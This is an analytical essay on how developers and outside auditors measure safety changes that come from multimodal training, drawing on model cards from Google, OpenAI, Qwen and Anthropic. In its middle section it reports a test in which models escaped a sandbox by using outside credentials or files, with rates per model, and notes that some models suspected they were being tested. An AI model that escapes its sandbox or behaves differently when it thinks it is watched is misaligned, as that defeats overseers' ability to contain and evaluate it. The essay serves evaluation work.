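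The choice of comparison model also affects how a release looks. A new model that breaks the rules in 5% of its answers is an improvement on an older Flash model that does so in 6%, but a regression from an older Pro model that does so in 4%. In October 2026, Google published a 14-page card and a 217-page safety report for its larger model, Gemini 4 Argon. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the scores for safety, tone and refusals improved. But he criticises Google for comparing Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always comes out ahead. He also writes that he often had "no way to tell" what the safety report's scores meant.

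Google has published more over time. In 2025, Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, had called the safety information in Gemini 2.5 Pro's six-page model card "meager". Argon's documents are far longer, but length alone doesn't make two releases comparable.

### A comparison with a known parent

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) describes a vision-language model that the company built from Gemini 3.5 Flash to help robots reason about space, time and physical objects. The company trained it on the Gemini 3.5 data and additional datasets of tasks in the physical world. Because the parent model and the purpose of the extra training are known, auditors could interpret a difference between these two models more easily than a difference between most releases.

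Google reports that the robotics model "performs similarly" to its parent model in following the content rules, but gives no figure, number of tests or breakdown by type of input. A model could perform similarly overall while becoming less safe on requests with images and safer on text-only ones. Google also reports significant gains on other safety tests, including tests of following safety instructions and monitoring people's safety. These measure how well a robot's model handles physical danger, so gains on them wouldn't rule out a change in how the model responds to harmful requests.

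Google could turn this into an audit by giving both models the same typed requests, with and without images, and publishing how many outcomes changed in each direction. Typed spatial problems could show whether practice with physical scenes also helps without a picture. The audit would still measure the effect of extra training on a model that could already process images, and the additional datasets may differ from ordinary image training in more than their subject. But it would avoid many of the other changes that come with a new generation of models.

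### Reports on text, reading and spatial ability

Some developers compare a vision-language model with a text-only one. The Qwen team found that its largest Qwen3-VL model beats its text-only counterpart on most language benchmarks, which is evidence that broad language ability can survive multimodal training, or even improve. It doesn't show that every text ability survives. Choi and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL gained on MMLU but lost on IFEval. InternVL3.5 did too, though its IFEval loss could be chance. A developer that published only the MMLU result would miss a loss that matters to anyone whose software depends on exact output.

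Results for each task are more useful than an average over many benchmarks, and results for each prompt would be better still. With those, outsiders could count the prompts a model answered correctly only before multimodal training and those it answered correctly only afterwards, and run McNemar's test themselves.

Google can't compare Gemma 4, its family of open models that take text and images, with a finished text-only version, because none preceded it. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) states that Gemma 4 "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". The nearest alternatives are an earlier Gemma release or an unrelated text-only model, and both differ from Gemma 4 in many ways besides images. Google's older open models are easier to audit in this respect, because Google published both the text-only Gemma 2 and PaliGemma 2, which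 it built from Gemma 2, so anyone can compare the two.

For reading and other visual abilities, Google's model cards mostly compare releases with each other and with competitors' models. On CharXiv, which asks questions about charts, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 84.5% without tools and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 85.2%. On GDP.pdf, a test of understanding expert documents, the score rose from 22.0% to 34.0%. Google DeepMind gives each model's actual score on these tests, which it doesn't do for safety, so readers can see that the newer model still failed about two-thirds of the document test.

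These results can't show whether the gain came from better reading or better reasoning. To tell which, an auditor would also need both models' scores on the same documents as typed text. If those scores rose as much, the improvement would probably have little to do with vision. The small fall on charts might also be due to chance, and the card gives no margin of error.

### A multimodal safety score is not an audit of change

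Other developers report safety with images separately. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes a vision section in its safety tests, alongside sections on disallowed content and conversations about mental health. Separate reporting is useful because a combined score could hide poor performance on images.

However, a safety score for one finished model doesn't show what training changed. If a model gives harmful answers to 5% of requests with images, its language backbone might have had the same rate on those requests before multimodal training. Multimodal training might instead have raised the rate from 1%, or raised it to 40% before later safety training brought it down to 5%. The score is most of what someone needs to decide whether to use the model, but improving the training requires knowing how the rate changed.

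Scores from outside bodies have the same limitation. If MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, ranked models by how safely they respond to images, the ranking wouldn't show how any of them had changed. To measure change, MLCommons would have to test a model and its predecessor on the same prompts, or test one model with and without images.

### What government institutes and other outsiders test

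Outside evaluators sometimes test a model before its release, but they don't necessarily study how it handles images. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the model behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. The article discusses this testing in relation to escapes from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems.

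Anthropic's own sandbox test concerns a different risk from the ones that image audits study, but it is a good example of how to report changes between releases. The company ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. The share in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox was:

| Model | Scenarios (%) |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21 |
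| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1 |

Anthropic gives the actual rates and the approximate number of tests, so readers can judge whether the differences could be due to chance. If each model attempted every scenario, the gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 would be about four scenarios, which could easily be chance, but the fall from 21% to 3.1% would be more than 300, which is too many. If Anthropic had reported only changes from the previous release, as Google does for image safety, readers would have seen the large fall but not how often the new model still escaped.

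A model might still behave differently outside the test. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than Anthropic's other recent models to write that they suspected a test. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. An image audit could have the same problem, because a blank square attached to a list of suspicious requests looks artificial, and a model that recognises a test might refuse more often than it would for a customer.

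Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also has sections on independent external testing for three kinds of misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Tests like these help establish whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. They could include images, such as a photograph of laboratory equipment, but finding that a model can give dangerous help wouldn't show whether it learned to do so from images or text.

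Readers also need to know who tested the model and what access they had. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, notes that Google mentioned external raters in its red-teaming of the Gemini app but didn't name them. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Without knowing what access the raters had, outsiders can't tell whether they examined the model itself or the finished product with all its filters.

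Academic groups have therefore done most of the direct work on changes linked to images. Zhang et al. and Choi et al. both report how many outcomes changed in each direction, information that is missing from Google's cards.

### What an interface can and can't reveal

An outsider with access to a model's interface can compare its answers with and without an image, or its answers to the same text when typed and when shown as an image. These tests are cheap, but a hosted service may use more than one model. When safety filters in Claude Fable 5.2 block a request about cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic returns an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. An auditor who didn't notice the switch would attribute the older model's behaviour to the new one.

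Filters can also change between releases. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. An outsider comparing the two services might conclude that training had made the model more willing to help, when much of the difference could come from the filters. Auditors therefore need access without filters. Developers can test their own models this way, as Anthropic did when it turned off the safeguards on Opus 5.5 for a cybersecurity comparison. Anthropic also lets approved organisations use Mythos 5.2, which shares Fable's underlying model but has looser safeguards.

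Some products switch models by design. Kumari (2026), in *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen AI model*, describes Orchestrator, a tool in Google's Antigravity software that moves between two Gemini 4 models during a task. One model may plan the work and the other carry it out. An auditor studying one of them should call it directly and keep its reasoning effort constant. Gemini 3.8 Flash has adjustable effort levels, and a change in effort could affect a model's answers as much as a change in its training.

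Open weights remove most of these problems. An auditor can run Gemma 4 without a company's filters, examine its internal activity and repeat a test years later. Google DeepMind licenses the 31-billion-parameter version for wide use, and Li and colleagues included it in their tests with and without images. But the finished weights don't include the model's training history, so an outsider who removes a direction linked to vision can see which answers change but not when the model came to depend on that direction.

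Tracing a behavioural change to a particular part of training requires checkpoints, or at least a detailed account of what changed between versions. Google's recent model cards give little of either. The card for Gemini 3.8 Flash refers readers to the Gemini 3.7 Flash card for information about architecture and training data, and that card refers them to the one for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google DeepMind says that Gemini 3.8 Flash builds on its predecessor and is better at software engineering and office work, but doesn't say how much of the new training, if any, involved images. The 5.4-point rise in violations in other languages could have come from the new coding data, a change in safety training or something else, and so could a rise on images.

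A developer could answer many of these questions without releasing any weights. It could save a checkpoint before and after each stage of multimodal training, give every checkpoint the same harmful, harmless and borderline requests, and publish the number of outcomes that changed in each direction. A natively multimodal model's earliest checkpoints would not be text-only, but they would still show when a behaviour appeared. This testing need not take much computing power. Lee and colleagues' safety tests added little to their training time, and although a frontier model would take longer to test, the tests would still use a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train it.
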